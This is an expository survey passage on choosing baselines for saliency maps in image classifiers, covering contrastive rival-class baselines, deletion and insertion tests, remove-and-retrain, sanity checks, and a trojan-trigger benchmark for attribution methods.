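*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when two features are collinear (one is a linear function of the other), ranking them amounts to a coin flip. Neighbouring pixels in a smooth part of a photograph are nearly collinear, so the exact order of pixels on a saliency map may mean little, even when the region as a whole matters.

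### What attributions can't reveal

People often use saliency maps to predict what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at this for reasonably flexible classifiers, such as neural networks. Their result covers methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and Shapley values.

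An example with a single pixel shows how this can happen. Let the baseline be 0 and the target 0.5, and consider two classifiers:

- The first has the score F = x, so it rises steadily with brightness.
- The second rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.25, then falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 0.75.

Both classifiers score 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at the target, so completeness requires the pixel's attribution to be 0.5 in both cases. But if we brighten the pixel from 0.5 to 0.6, the first classifier's score rises to 0.6 and the second's falls to 0.3. The attribution doesn't show this difference, though the plain gradient, which doesn't satisfy completeness, does. It is +1 for the first classifier and −2 for the second.

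The problem remains when there are more pixels. If the score is a sum of terms that each depend on one pixel, integrated gradients and Shapley values assign each pixel the change in its own term between baseline and target, regardless of that term's value at other pixel values.

The theorem doesn't show that the attributions are wrong. In the example, the pixel does account for a difference of 0.5 from the baseline, which is what the saliency problem is about. But we can't conclude from a positive attribution that more of the feature would raise the score. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what we want to know and then testing the classifier directly. To learn the effect of brightening a pixel, for example, we can brighten it and run the classifier again.

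The theorem doesn't apply to ReX, because ReX runs the classifier on altered images and a sufficient set isn't a complete and linear attribution. But ReX tests each pixel only as on or off. In the one-pixel example, both classifiers score 0.5 with the pixel on and 0 with it off, so ReX couldn't distinguish them either.

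## Comparing the image with one of another class

A neutral baseline helps to explain why a classifier chose a class rather than nothing at all, but people often want to know why it chose one class rather than another. If it labels an English foxhound "beagle", for example, they may want to know why it didn't choose "English foxhound". The two breeds look alike, and under Lipton's difference condition the features they share can't explain the choice. The saliency map should therefore omit those features, even though omitting shared features was a fault when the baseline was supposed to be neutral.

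We can see the effect by adding a second class, "bright", to the two-pixel classifier. The score for "step" is still F = right × (1 − left), and the score for "bright" is G = right × left. A high score for either class requires a bright right pixel, so only the left pixel separates them. The target (0, 1) scores 1 for "step" and 0 for "bright". The all-white image (1, 1) scores 0 for "step" and 1 for "bright", so it is a clear example of "bright". The table gives the integrated gradients attributions for F alone and for F − G, the lead of "step" over "bright".

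| Baseline | Score explained | Left pixel | Right pixel | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0), all black | F | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0), all black | F − G | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1), the rival image | F | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1), the rival image | F − G | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The white baseline assigns all the credit to the left pixel, which is the correct answer to "why step rather than bright?", while the black baseline assigns it all to the right pixel, which doesn't distinguish the two classes. Replacing F with F − G doesn't help, because the left pixel stays dark from the black image to the target, so G never rises above 0.

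Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021), in *GANMEX*, argue that the same thing happens in real classifiers. The probability of "orange" likely stays near zero all the way from a black image to a photograph of an apple, so subtracting it hardly changes the map. In their tests, changing the rival class only slightly altered maps made with a baseline of zeros.

### Changing the score but not the baseline

This argument is about probabilities. Raw scores can behave differently, because evidence that two classes share raises both scores. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) divides the difference between two raw scores among concepts, which are recurring patterns in the activity of a late layer. The paper's example uses ten concepts extracted from a ResNet50's responses to beagles, and integrated gradients with a baseline in which every concept is absent. Since integrated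 gradients is linear, each concept's attribution is its effect on the "beagle" score minus its effect on the "English foxhound" score.

Several concepts strongly raised the scores for both "beagle" and "English foxhound", so their effects on the difference between the scores partly cancelled. One of the beagle concepts favoured "English foxhound". When the rival was the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with the beagle less often, more of the concepts clearly favoured "beagle". Across 202 pairs of classes, removing the top two concepts changed the difference in score more than removing random ones. So a baseline without a rival can work, at least for raw scores and concepts.

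Many popular saliency maps hardly depend on the class, so the map for "beagle" could easily be almost the same as the map for "English foxhound". In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) made one map for a classifier's top class and another for its second choice, and measured the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in each. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below 50%. Grad-CAM failed on ResNet-50, VGG-19 and ConvNeXt. It passed on DenseNet-201, but failed there too with a different late layer.

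Their own method, CASE, changes Grad-CAM as follows:

1. Find the three classes that the classifier most often confuses with the target's class, using photographs kept out of training.
2. Compute the gradient of the target's class score with respect to a late layer, and the average gradient for the three rivals.
3. Subtract the part of the target's gradient that points in the same direction as the rivals' average.
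4. Make the map from what remains.

If g is the target's gradient and r the rivals' average, the remainder is

g − (g·r / ‖r‖²) × r

Suppose a layer had only two channels, one for feathers and one for a red breast. If the gradient for "robin" is (1, 1) and the average for similar birds is (1, 0), the remainder is (0, 1), which leaves only the red breast.

CASE passed the test on all four networks, although its design makes this likely. Two random maps would also pass, because they would share only about 5% of their top pixels. A high overlap isn't always a fault, since a classifier could use the same beak to recognise two kinds of bird, using its shape for one and its colour for the other.

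Williamson and colleagues therefore also removed the pixels each method ranked highest and measured the fall in confidence. CASE and Grad-CAM did about equally well. On VGG-19, though, removing LayerCAM's top pixels lowered confidence by 0.154, compared with 0.132 for CASE. The researchers argue that this is because the features that most support a class's score can be ones it shares with rival classes.

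### Generating the nearest image of the other class

The alternative is to replace the baseline with an image of the rival class. A photograph from the training data would do, but it usually differs from the target in many irrelevant ways, such as the background and the position of the animal. Shih and colleagues instead look for the closest realistic image that the classifier assigns to the rival class. Ideally they would find the image x' that minimises

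‖x − x'‖ − log R(x') − log S(x')

where R is the probability that x' is a realistic image and S is the classifier's score for the rival class. The first term keeps x' close to the target. The second should exclude adversarial images, and the third makes sure that the classifier sees the rival class.

To approximate this, they used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones, so that each improves by competing with the other. They started from StarGAN, which converts an image from one class to another and normally trains a second discriminator to recognise the classes. They replaced this second discriminator with the classifier they wanted to explain, kept the classifier's weights fixed, and added a penalty for every difference from the target.

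Both changes mattered. When the GAN learned the classes by itself, the maps stayed much the same even after the researchers replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, so they can't have been explaining that classifier. Without the penalty, the generator could turn a red digit into a green one, although colour was unrelated to the label. With both changes, it could turn a 0 into a 6 by erasing the top right of the 0 and closing the lower loop, without changing the rest of the stroke.

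One test with known answers uses pictures made by pasting a pizza or a stop sign onto a bedroom or a bamboo forest. Each of the four combinations is a class. If two classes have the same scene, the attribution should lie on the object, and if they have the same object, it should lie on the scene. The table gives the average attribution per pixel in the shared area divided by that in the area that differs, so lower is better. All the maps come from integrated gradients or, for the average, expected gradients.

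| Baseline | Only the object differs | Only the scene differs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All zeros | 0.711 | 2.440 |
| Nearest training image of the rival class | 0.850 | 1.254 |
| Average over training images of the rival class | 0.610 | 1.074 |
| GANMEX | 0.459 | 1.027 |

GANMEX did best in both cases, but its maps still assigned slightly more importance per pixel to the shared object than to the scene that distinguished the classes. When the scene differed, most of the improvement came from using any image of the other class, which doesn't require a GAN. In other tests, the average over training images sometimes did better than GANMEX.

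Training the GAN took 5 to 24 hours for images of at most 32 by 32 pixels, and Shih and colleagues do not resolve how to train it well for many classes. Generators have improved since then. According to *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), diffusion models have become the standard. They add enough noise to the target to erase its details and then remove the noise step by step, steering the result towards the other class.

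### Using real tissue from the other class

Pathology slides are too large to process whole, so the usual approach is to cut a slide into patches, convert each patch into a list of features, and use a classifier to combine these lists into one label. A baseline of zeros may have an unintended meaning in such a list, so *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (Vu, Vo and colleagues, 2025) explains slides with tumours by comparing them with patches drawn at random from 30 tumour-free slides.

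They also change what the attributions divide up. Let f be the list of raw scores for all classes. At each point z on the straight path from x' to x, they measure

D(z) = ‖f(z) − f(x')‖²

which is the squared distance between the scores at that point and the scores at the baseline. Integrated gradients then divides D(x) among the features. To test the result, they began with tumour-free patches, replaced them with the target's patches in order of attribution, and tracked how soon the classifier gave the right label. Higher scores are better. CLAM is a widely used slide classifier, and integrated decision gradients is a method that concentrates on the part of the path where the decision changes.

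| Method | Breast cancer, CLAM | Breast cancer, simpler network | Lung adenocarcinoma, simpler network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | 0.893 | 0.961 | 0.140 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.891 | 0.962 | 0.139 |
| Integrated decision gradients | 0.737 | 0.850 | 0.302 |
| Contrastive integrated gradients | 0.950 | 0.965 | 0.281 |

The new method did clearly better than the others on breast cancer with CLAM, only slightly better with the simpler network, and worse than integrated decision gradients on this type of lung cancer. These results don't show that tumour-free tissue is a better baseline, because every method in the table except the plain gradient used it. Any advantage of the new method over integrated gradients must therefore come from the squared distance. The plain gradient, which has no baseline, did as well as integrated gradients.

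### Changing one property by degrees

An image of another class usually differs from the target in several properties, so to test whether one property matters, we can change only that one. Penzel and Denzler (2026), in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, give an image-editing model a written instruction, such as to darken a dog's fur. They gradually raise the setting that controls how closely the editing model follows the instruction, which produces a series of pictures with darker and darker fur. They run the classifier on each picture and average the absolute slope of its score from step to step. To check that the result isn't noise, they shuffle the order of the scores 10,000 times and compare the resulting averages with the original.

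Comparing only the first and last pictures can miss an effect that appears in the intermediate steps. In one of their illustrations, a young person's brown hair turns grey and then white. An age classifier might predict "older" for grey hair and "young" again for white, since some young people have platinum blonde hair.

They trained three classifiers to distinguish cats from dogs, one on ordinary photographs, one on dark cats and light dogs, and one on light cats and dark dogs. When they darkened the fur of a light dog, both biased classifiers changed their label, but the ordinary one did not. Darkening the background changed little. The average slope was less informative here, at about 0.011 for the biased classifiers and 0.010 for the ordinary one, so the whole curve is worth looking at.

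The average slope was also better than saliency maps at predicting whether an edit would change the label. For the classifier trained on dark cats, it was right 84% of the time, against at most 68% for the six saliency methods. This comparison favours the slope because it is calculated from the classifier's scores for the edited pictures, which already show whether the label changed. Penzel and Denzler present their method as a complement to saliency maps. The method requires the user to name a property in advance, and the editing model sometimes fails to make the requested change.

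### What can go wrong with a rival image

A generator can change more of an image than is necessary to change its class. Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, edited a photograph of a smiling woman until a classifier no longer detected the smile. Subtracting one picture from the other revealed changes to the hair clip, eyes and nose, although only the mouth seemed to have changed. With true gradients, integrated gradients gives no credit to a changed pixel that doesn't affect the classifier's output, so it can filter out harmless changes like these.

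To use only the classifier's output, Sobieski and Biecek estimate each pixel's slope by dividing the change in the whole score by the change in that pixel. If every pixel changed at a steady rate, this formula would assign the entire difference in score to each of them, even those that don't affect the score. Their map of one example plausibly highlighted the teeth and the tip of the nose and gave almost no weight to the other changes, but given this flaw, it is weak evidence that the method separates the two kinds of change.

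The edit can also fail to change the label. Their method changed it for 97.5% of face photographs with "smile", but for only 74.7% of chest X-rays with "lung lesion".

The choice of comparison class needs a reason too, since an ImageNet photograph has 999 possible ones. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, point out that fur texture may distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but not a dog from a cat. They choose the class with the second-highest score from the same group, such as another dog. CASE instead bases its choice on the classifier's usual mistakes. If the classifier has mislabelled a picture, the correct class is the obvious choice.

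Comparing the image with one of a similar class can hide a serious fault in the classifier. Suppose a classifier recognises both huskies and malamutes by the snow around them. If we compare a husky in the snow with a malamute in the snow, the saliency map doesn't highlight the snow, and the user never learns that the classifier depends on it.

The total of the attributions also needs careful interpretation. Suppose a photograph scores 0.6 for "beagle" and 0.3 for "English foxhound", and the rival image scores 0.2 and 0.7. The lead of "beagle" over "English foxhound" is 0.3 in the photograph and −0.5 in the rival image, so the attributions add up to 0.8, which is more than the photograph's whole "beagle" score. With the squared distance that Vu and colleagues use, the total is a sum of squared differences between scores. If the raw scores are (3, −1) for the target and (−2, 2) for the baseline,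 the attributions add up to 5² + 3² = 34. A positive attribution then means that a feature moves the scores away from the baseline's, but the feature may not support the target's class.

### Choosing between a neutral baseline and a rival image

A neutral baseline is better for finding out what a label depends on overall, including shortcuts such as snow that similar classes may share. It is also better when there is no particular class to compare with, because an arbitrarily chosen class would determine much of the result.

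An image from a rival class is a better baseline when there is a definite alternative. Visser and colleagues mention wrong labels, classes that the classifier often confuses, and predictions in which two classes score almost the same. For instance, when a classifier labelled ships as aeroplanes, Shih and colleagues made maps with the correct class as the rival, and these highlighted the pointed front and the missing sea horizon. A map of everything that supported "aeroplane" might have mostly highlighted features that ships also have.

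*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) generates a healthy version of a patient's scan and uses it as the baseline for integrated gradients. This baseline belongs to the other class and, if the edit works, also lacks the signs of disease. But to explain the label "healthy", we need a baseline that shows disease, and one with a tumour in a particular place explains only why the classifier found no tumour there.

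## Testing saliency maps when the test needs a baseline too

Nobody knows in advance which pixels a real classifier relies on, so a saliency map can't be checked against a known correct answer. Some tests instead compare the map with boxes that people have drawn around objects. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, objected that a classifier may recognise a car partly by the road beneath it, in which case a map that correctly highlights the road would score badly against the boxes. They proposed two tests, deletion and insertion, that involve only the classifier. Both remain standard, and *PhaseWin* (2026), which presents a faster way to search for important regions, uses them as its main measure of quality.

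### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test removes pixels from the target, from most to least important according to the map, and tracks the class score. The result is the area under the score curve, which is roughly the average score along the way. A good map should make the score collapse early, so a smaller area is better. The insertion test starts with none of the target's pixels and adds them in the same order, so a larger area is better.

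As with masks, "removing" a pixel means replacing it, so the test needs its own baseline. The replacement pixels can mislead the classifier. For example, it might mistake an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background for a balloon.

Petsiuk and colleagues therefore insert pixels into a blurred copy of the image, which has no sharp edges and gave every method a higher insertion score. For deletion, they replace pixels with a constant colour, because a good classifier can often guess what a small blurred patch contained. They chose both fillings partly for their effect on the score. That choice makes the tests sensitive, but it doesn't show that either filling is neutral.

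The table shows how much the deletion result for the two-pixel classifier, F = right × (1 − left), depends on what fills the removed pixels. Each result is for the target (0, 1) and averages the scores after one and two removals.

| Pixel removed first | Black filling | White filling | Grey filling | Reversed filling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0 |

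Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives all the credit to the right pixel, so its map gets the best possible result with black filling and the worst with white. With a white baseline the results are the opposite, so each map does best when the filling matches its baseline. The grey and reversed fillings don't distinguish between the two maps.

### Rankings that change with the filling

Picard and colleagues measured how serious this is for real networks. They ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods, using a ResNet50 and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and repeated it with different fillings. Across the study they used 11:

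- three plain colours taken from outside the photograph (zero, the average and the median of the dataset) and one random colour
- two kinds of random noise
- the photograph's own average colour, and its pixels shuffled either nearby or across the whole image
- two versions that scramble the photograph's frequencies

The ranking of the methods varied so much with the filling that someone could choose a filling to make a favoured method look good. Deletion rankings were equally unstable for a vision transformer tested with nine fillings.

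The insertion rankings for the ResNet50 were much more stable, but Picard and colleagues found that about 80% of the insertion score came from altered images far outside the training distribution. In the deletion test, about 80% of the score came from images that were still fairly ordinary for the network.

The difference arises because insertion starts from an image made entirely of filling. A map does well if it quickly gets the network out of this strange state, and that task may be much the same for any filling. The stable rankings could therefore reflect how the network handles strange images more than which map is right. On the vision transformer, the insertion rankings depended more on the filling.

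*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion for a similar reason, since deletion starts close to the original photograph. The paper adds that insertion favours maps that spread importance widely, because they restore more secondary detail. This may be why RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced alongside the tests, does well on insertion.

One proposed remedy is to subtract the deletion score from the insertion score, as Kim and colleagues did when they compared paths. An earlier study found that this made the rankings consistent. Picard and colleagues tried it with 10 fillings and 12 methods, and the rankings still changed. They suspect that the earlier study left out the fillings that remove the most information.

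### Why each filling has its own best map

The problem doesn't depend on anything complicated about deep networks. Picard and colleagues show that it already occurs in a linear classifier, which has the score

F(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

where d is the number of pixels. If the filling is zero, removing pixel i lowers the score by wᵢxᵢ. The first pixel we remove stays missing for all d steps of the test, the second for d − 1 steps, and the last for only one. To get the lowest total, we should therefore remove the pixel with the largest wᵢxᵢ first, then the next largest, and so on. A standard result called the rearrangement inequality confirms that no other order does better.

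Gradient times input, integrated gradients with a zero baseline, RISE, and setting one pixel at a time to zero all give exactly this order.

Suppose "removing" a pixel means adding random noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The noise averages ½, so it changes the expected score by wᵢ/2, however bright the pixel was. The change depends only on the weights, which the plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure. Picard and colleagues conclude that these two methods are optimal for this way of removing pixels.

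Their proof has a sign error. Adding positive noise to a pixel with a positive weight raises the score, so reversing the gradient's order gives the lowest deletion score. The main point still holds, because the best order under noise depends only on the weights, whereas under zero filling it depends on wᵢxᵢ. For example, if two pixels have weights 1 and 3 and brightness 0.9 and 0.1, zero filling lowers the score by 0.9 and 0.3, while the noise raises it by 0.5 and 1.5 on average.

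The argument for zero extends to any fixed filling image c. Removing pixel i then lowers the score by

wᵢ(xᵢ − cᵢ)

which is the integrated gradients attribution with c as its baseline. For a linear classifier, then, integrated gradients always gets the best possible deletion score if it uses the same baseline as the test. A low score can't tell us whether that baseline was a good choice.

### Designing a better filling

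Picard and colleagues found a conflict between removing information from an image and keeping the image similar to ordinary ones. Many existing fillings didn't reliably remove information. When the researchers filled an entire image, the ResNet50 still confidently predicted a class for most of the fillings they tested.

They argue that a filling should depend on the classifier, because a grey patch that looks empty to a person may still carry information for a network. They also argue that it shouldn't depend on the photograph, because it could then restore information that was removed. For example, a generative model might restore the snow around a husky.

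To meet both demands, they generate an image for which the last layer of the network receives only zeros:

1. Describe an image as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position. This is the Fourier transform.
2. Fix the strength of every wave at its average over the dataset, which keeps the image somewhat similar to a photograph.
3. Adjust only the positions, φ, to minimise ‖h(φ)‖², where h(φ) is the list of numbers that reaches the last layer.

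If h reaches zero, the raw scores are just the last layer's biases, which are the same for every image. The resulting images differed greatly between the nine networks tested and were a better compromise than the usual fillings.

This is a sensible way to define an empty image for a particular network. But the researchers used the size of the raw scores to measure how much information was removed, and an image that sends zeros to the last layer will do well on that measure almost by design. They also acknowledge that the search may not find the best image. A better compromise also doesn't show that the new filling ranks attribution methods correctly, since that would require knowing which maps are right.

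### Training a method on the test

If the tests did measure the quality of a map, the obvious strategy would be to optimise the test score directly. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, do this with their method Ra-NEM. They train a second network to rank the pixels of a photograph, and leave the classifier unchanged. At each training step they keep a random number of the top-ranked pixels, replace the rest with zeros, blur or random noise (chosen at random), and adjust the second network to raise the class score.

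They then tested nine methods on four classifiers, scoring each method by its insertion score with blur minus its deletion score with zero filling. Ra-NEM had the highest average, 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for integrated gradients. It came first on three classifiers but fifth on VGG16. They also repeated the test on ConvNeXt with each filling.

| Method | Noise | Zero | Blur |
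| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 |
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 |

The methods rank in the same order in every column, which seems to contradict Picard and colleagues. But the table has only three methods and three fillings, and Ra-NEM was trained on all three fillings. Ra-NEM's lead over RISE also shrinks from 0.199 with zero filling to 0.063 with blur.

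Ra-NEM also did well on the share of the image that has to be replaced before the label changes. On ResNet50 this was 17%, against 24% for RISE. The replacement value was again zero, though, so this is further evidence that Ra-NEM finds pixels whose replacement with zeros affects the network. It is less clear whether the network relied on those pixels in the original photograph, because a method that trains on a test can also learn the test's faults.

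### Retraining after removal

Another approach is to teach the network that the filling means nothing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call their version ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Make a saliency map for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixels of each image, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
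3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The further the accuracy falls, the better the map.

An experiment with random pixels shows why retraining matters. A ResNet-50 was 76.68% accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. When the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the label was therefore still in the images, and the original network failed mainly because it hadn't been trained on images like these. An ordinary deletion test can't distinguish this kind of failure from the loss of important pixels.

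Saliency maps from the plain gradient, integrated gradients with a black baseline, and guided backpropagation (which passes only positive signals back through the network) all did worse than a random ranking. SmoothGrad was no better. Two variants did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

ROAR doesn't show that integrated gradients is worse than guessing, because it tests a new network, which may use features that the original ignored. Suppose the training data for the two-pixel classifier consist only of (0, 1), labelled "step", and (1, 0), labelled "no step". If we replace either pixel with grey in every image, a retrained network can still be accurate using the other. Its accuracy stays at 100% until both pixels are replaced, so ROAR can't rank them, although the original classifier uses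 both. Hooker and colleagues recognise this problem with redundant pixels and recommend testing several levels of removal.

Retraining doesn't make the filling completely uninformative either. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new network can use the positions of the missing pixels as clues. For example, if the pixels removed using a saliency map exactly cover a bird, the network can use the bird-shaped hole to classify the image.

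The shape of the removed area can also affect the test result more than the saliency map's accuracy does. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed pixels at random from photographs of birds, without using any knowledge of the classifier. With half of each image removed, a retrained network was 71% accurate if the missing pixels were scattered, but only 28% accurate if they formed a single rectangle.

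This suggests that blurring a map, so that it removes solid areas, is an easy way to improve its ROAR score. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the classifier. Yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, and in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a later version of the test. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may succeed partly for a similar reason, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tend to remove whole objects.

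### Checking the total

Cui and Fan object to all removal tests. They compare such tests to asking who is responsible for a couple's child. Without the father there would be no child, so a test that removes him would give him all the credit, and the same is true of the mother. The criticism is fair when a test removes one feature at a time. The same problem arises with the reversed baseline in the two-pixel classifier, where removing either pixel brings the score to zero.

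Their alternative, the completeness error, measures only how far the attributions are from adding up to the difference in score between the image and the baseline, so it needs no replacement pixels other than the map's own baseline. But as Sarpong and Commey point out, any method that satisfies completeness passes this test trivially.

The test also can't be used to choose between baselines, because integrated gradients satisfies completeness with any of them. Cui and Fan similarly find small errors whichever layer of the network they use for the explanation. They see this as an advantage and infer that the explanations don't differ in quality. It seems more likely that the test can't detect the differences.

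*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) found that integrated gradients did poorly on ROAR despite satisfying completeness, and argued for testing methods experimentally on that basis. Because ROAR has its own biases, the result mainly shows that ROAR and completeness measure different things.

### Randomising the network

A saliency map should change if we change the network it is supposed to explain. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tests this by replacing the trained weights with random ones, either in the whole network or layer by layer, and comparing the maps before and after. The test removes no pixels, so it needs no filling. A second test compares maps from a network trained on the correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels.

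*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that guided backpropagation was among the methods that failed, although its maps look clear and do well on other measures. Like an edge detector, it seemed to show what was in the photograph regardless of what the network had learned.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reply that the problem may be the images. If an image contains only a handwritten digit, a trained network and a random one could both respond to the digit, so their maps would look alike even if the saliency method worked perfectly.

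They therefore designed tasks in which the right map should differ from a random network's map. In one, each image showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both objects for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. Both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed the check on these tasks.

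Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map must depend on the network, but think this requirement may be too weak to distinguish between methods. Møller and colleagues' results are consistent with this. For all nine methods they tested, the average correlation between maps from the trained and randomised networks was between −0.22 and 0.19. The check is still useful for rejecting a method whose maps don't depend on the network, but it is little help in evaluating the baseline. Maps made with black and white baselines can both change when the weights do, and still mark different pixels as important.

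### Planting a feature

Another advantage of the espresso task is that the researchers knew the right answer. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted faults in a classifier so that they would know the answer too. They added a small picture to about one in every 3,000 training images and changed the label. Afterward, a smiley face pasted anywhere on a photograph made a ResNet50 classify the photograph as "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. This kind of fault is called a trojan, and the smiley face is its trigger. A good saliency map for "bullfrog" should highlight the smiley face.

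The researchers tested 16 attribution methods from a widely available library on two networks, using 100 photographs with triggers. They measured how well each map correlated with the trigger's position, and compared the methods with a simple edge detector that doesn't use the network. Only occlusion, Zeiler and Fergus's sliding-square method, consistently beat the edge detector. The plain gradient, LIME and a few others did somewhat better than the edge detector on average, but most methods performed poorly.

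An earlier analysis of the benchmark measured the average difference between each map and a correct map, which was 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. By this measure, every method except occlusion nearly always did worse than a blank map. The measure is harsh, though. A 64 by 64 pixel trigger covers only about 8% of a 224 by 224 image, so a blank map is already correct for the other 92%. A map that clearly highlighted the trigger could still score worse if it also had faint speckles everywhere else. The comparison with an edge detector is fairer, and most of the methods did badly on that too.

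Planted features can also reveal a baseline's blind spot, which the completeness error can't. If the trigger were a plain black square, integrated gradients with a black baseline would assign it no attribution, and we would see that the map missed a known cause. But we know only that the trigger caused the label, not which of its pixels the network uses, so a map that highlights only the smiley face's mouth may be correct. Trojans also tend to be unusually strong associations, and a method that finds them may miss subtler ones. Casper and colleagues note that occlusion, for example, has trouble with very small features, very large ones, and sets of features that work together.

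The benchmark was designed to measure practical use, but it made the task easier for saliency maps than it would be in practice, because every method received photographs that already contained the trigger. Someone looking for an unknown fault would first have to find such a photograph, and could then learn much of what the map shows by checking how the classifier labels the photograph.
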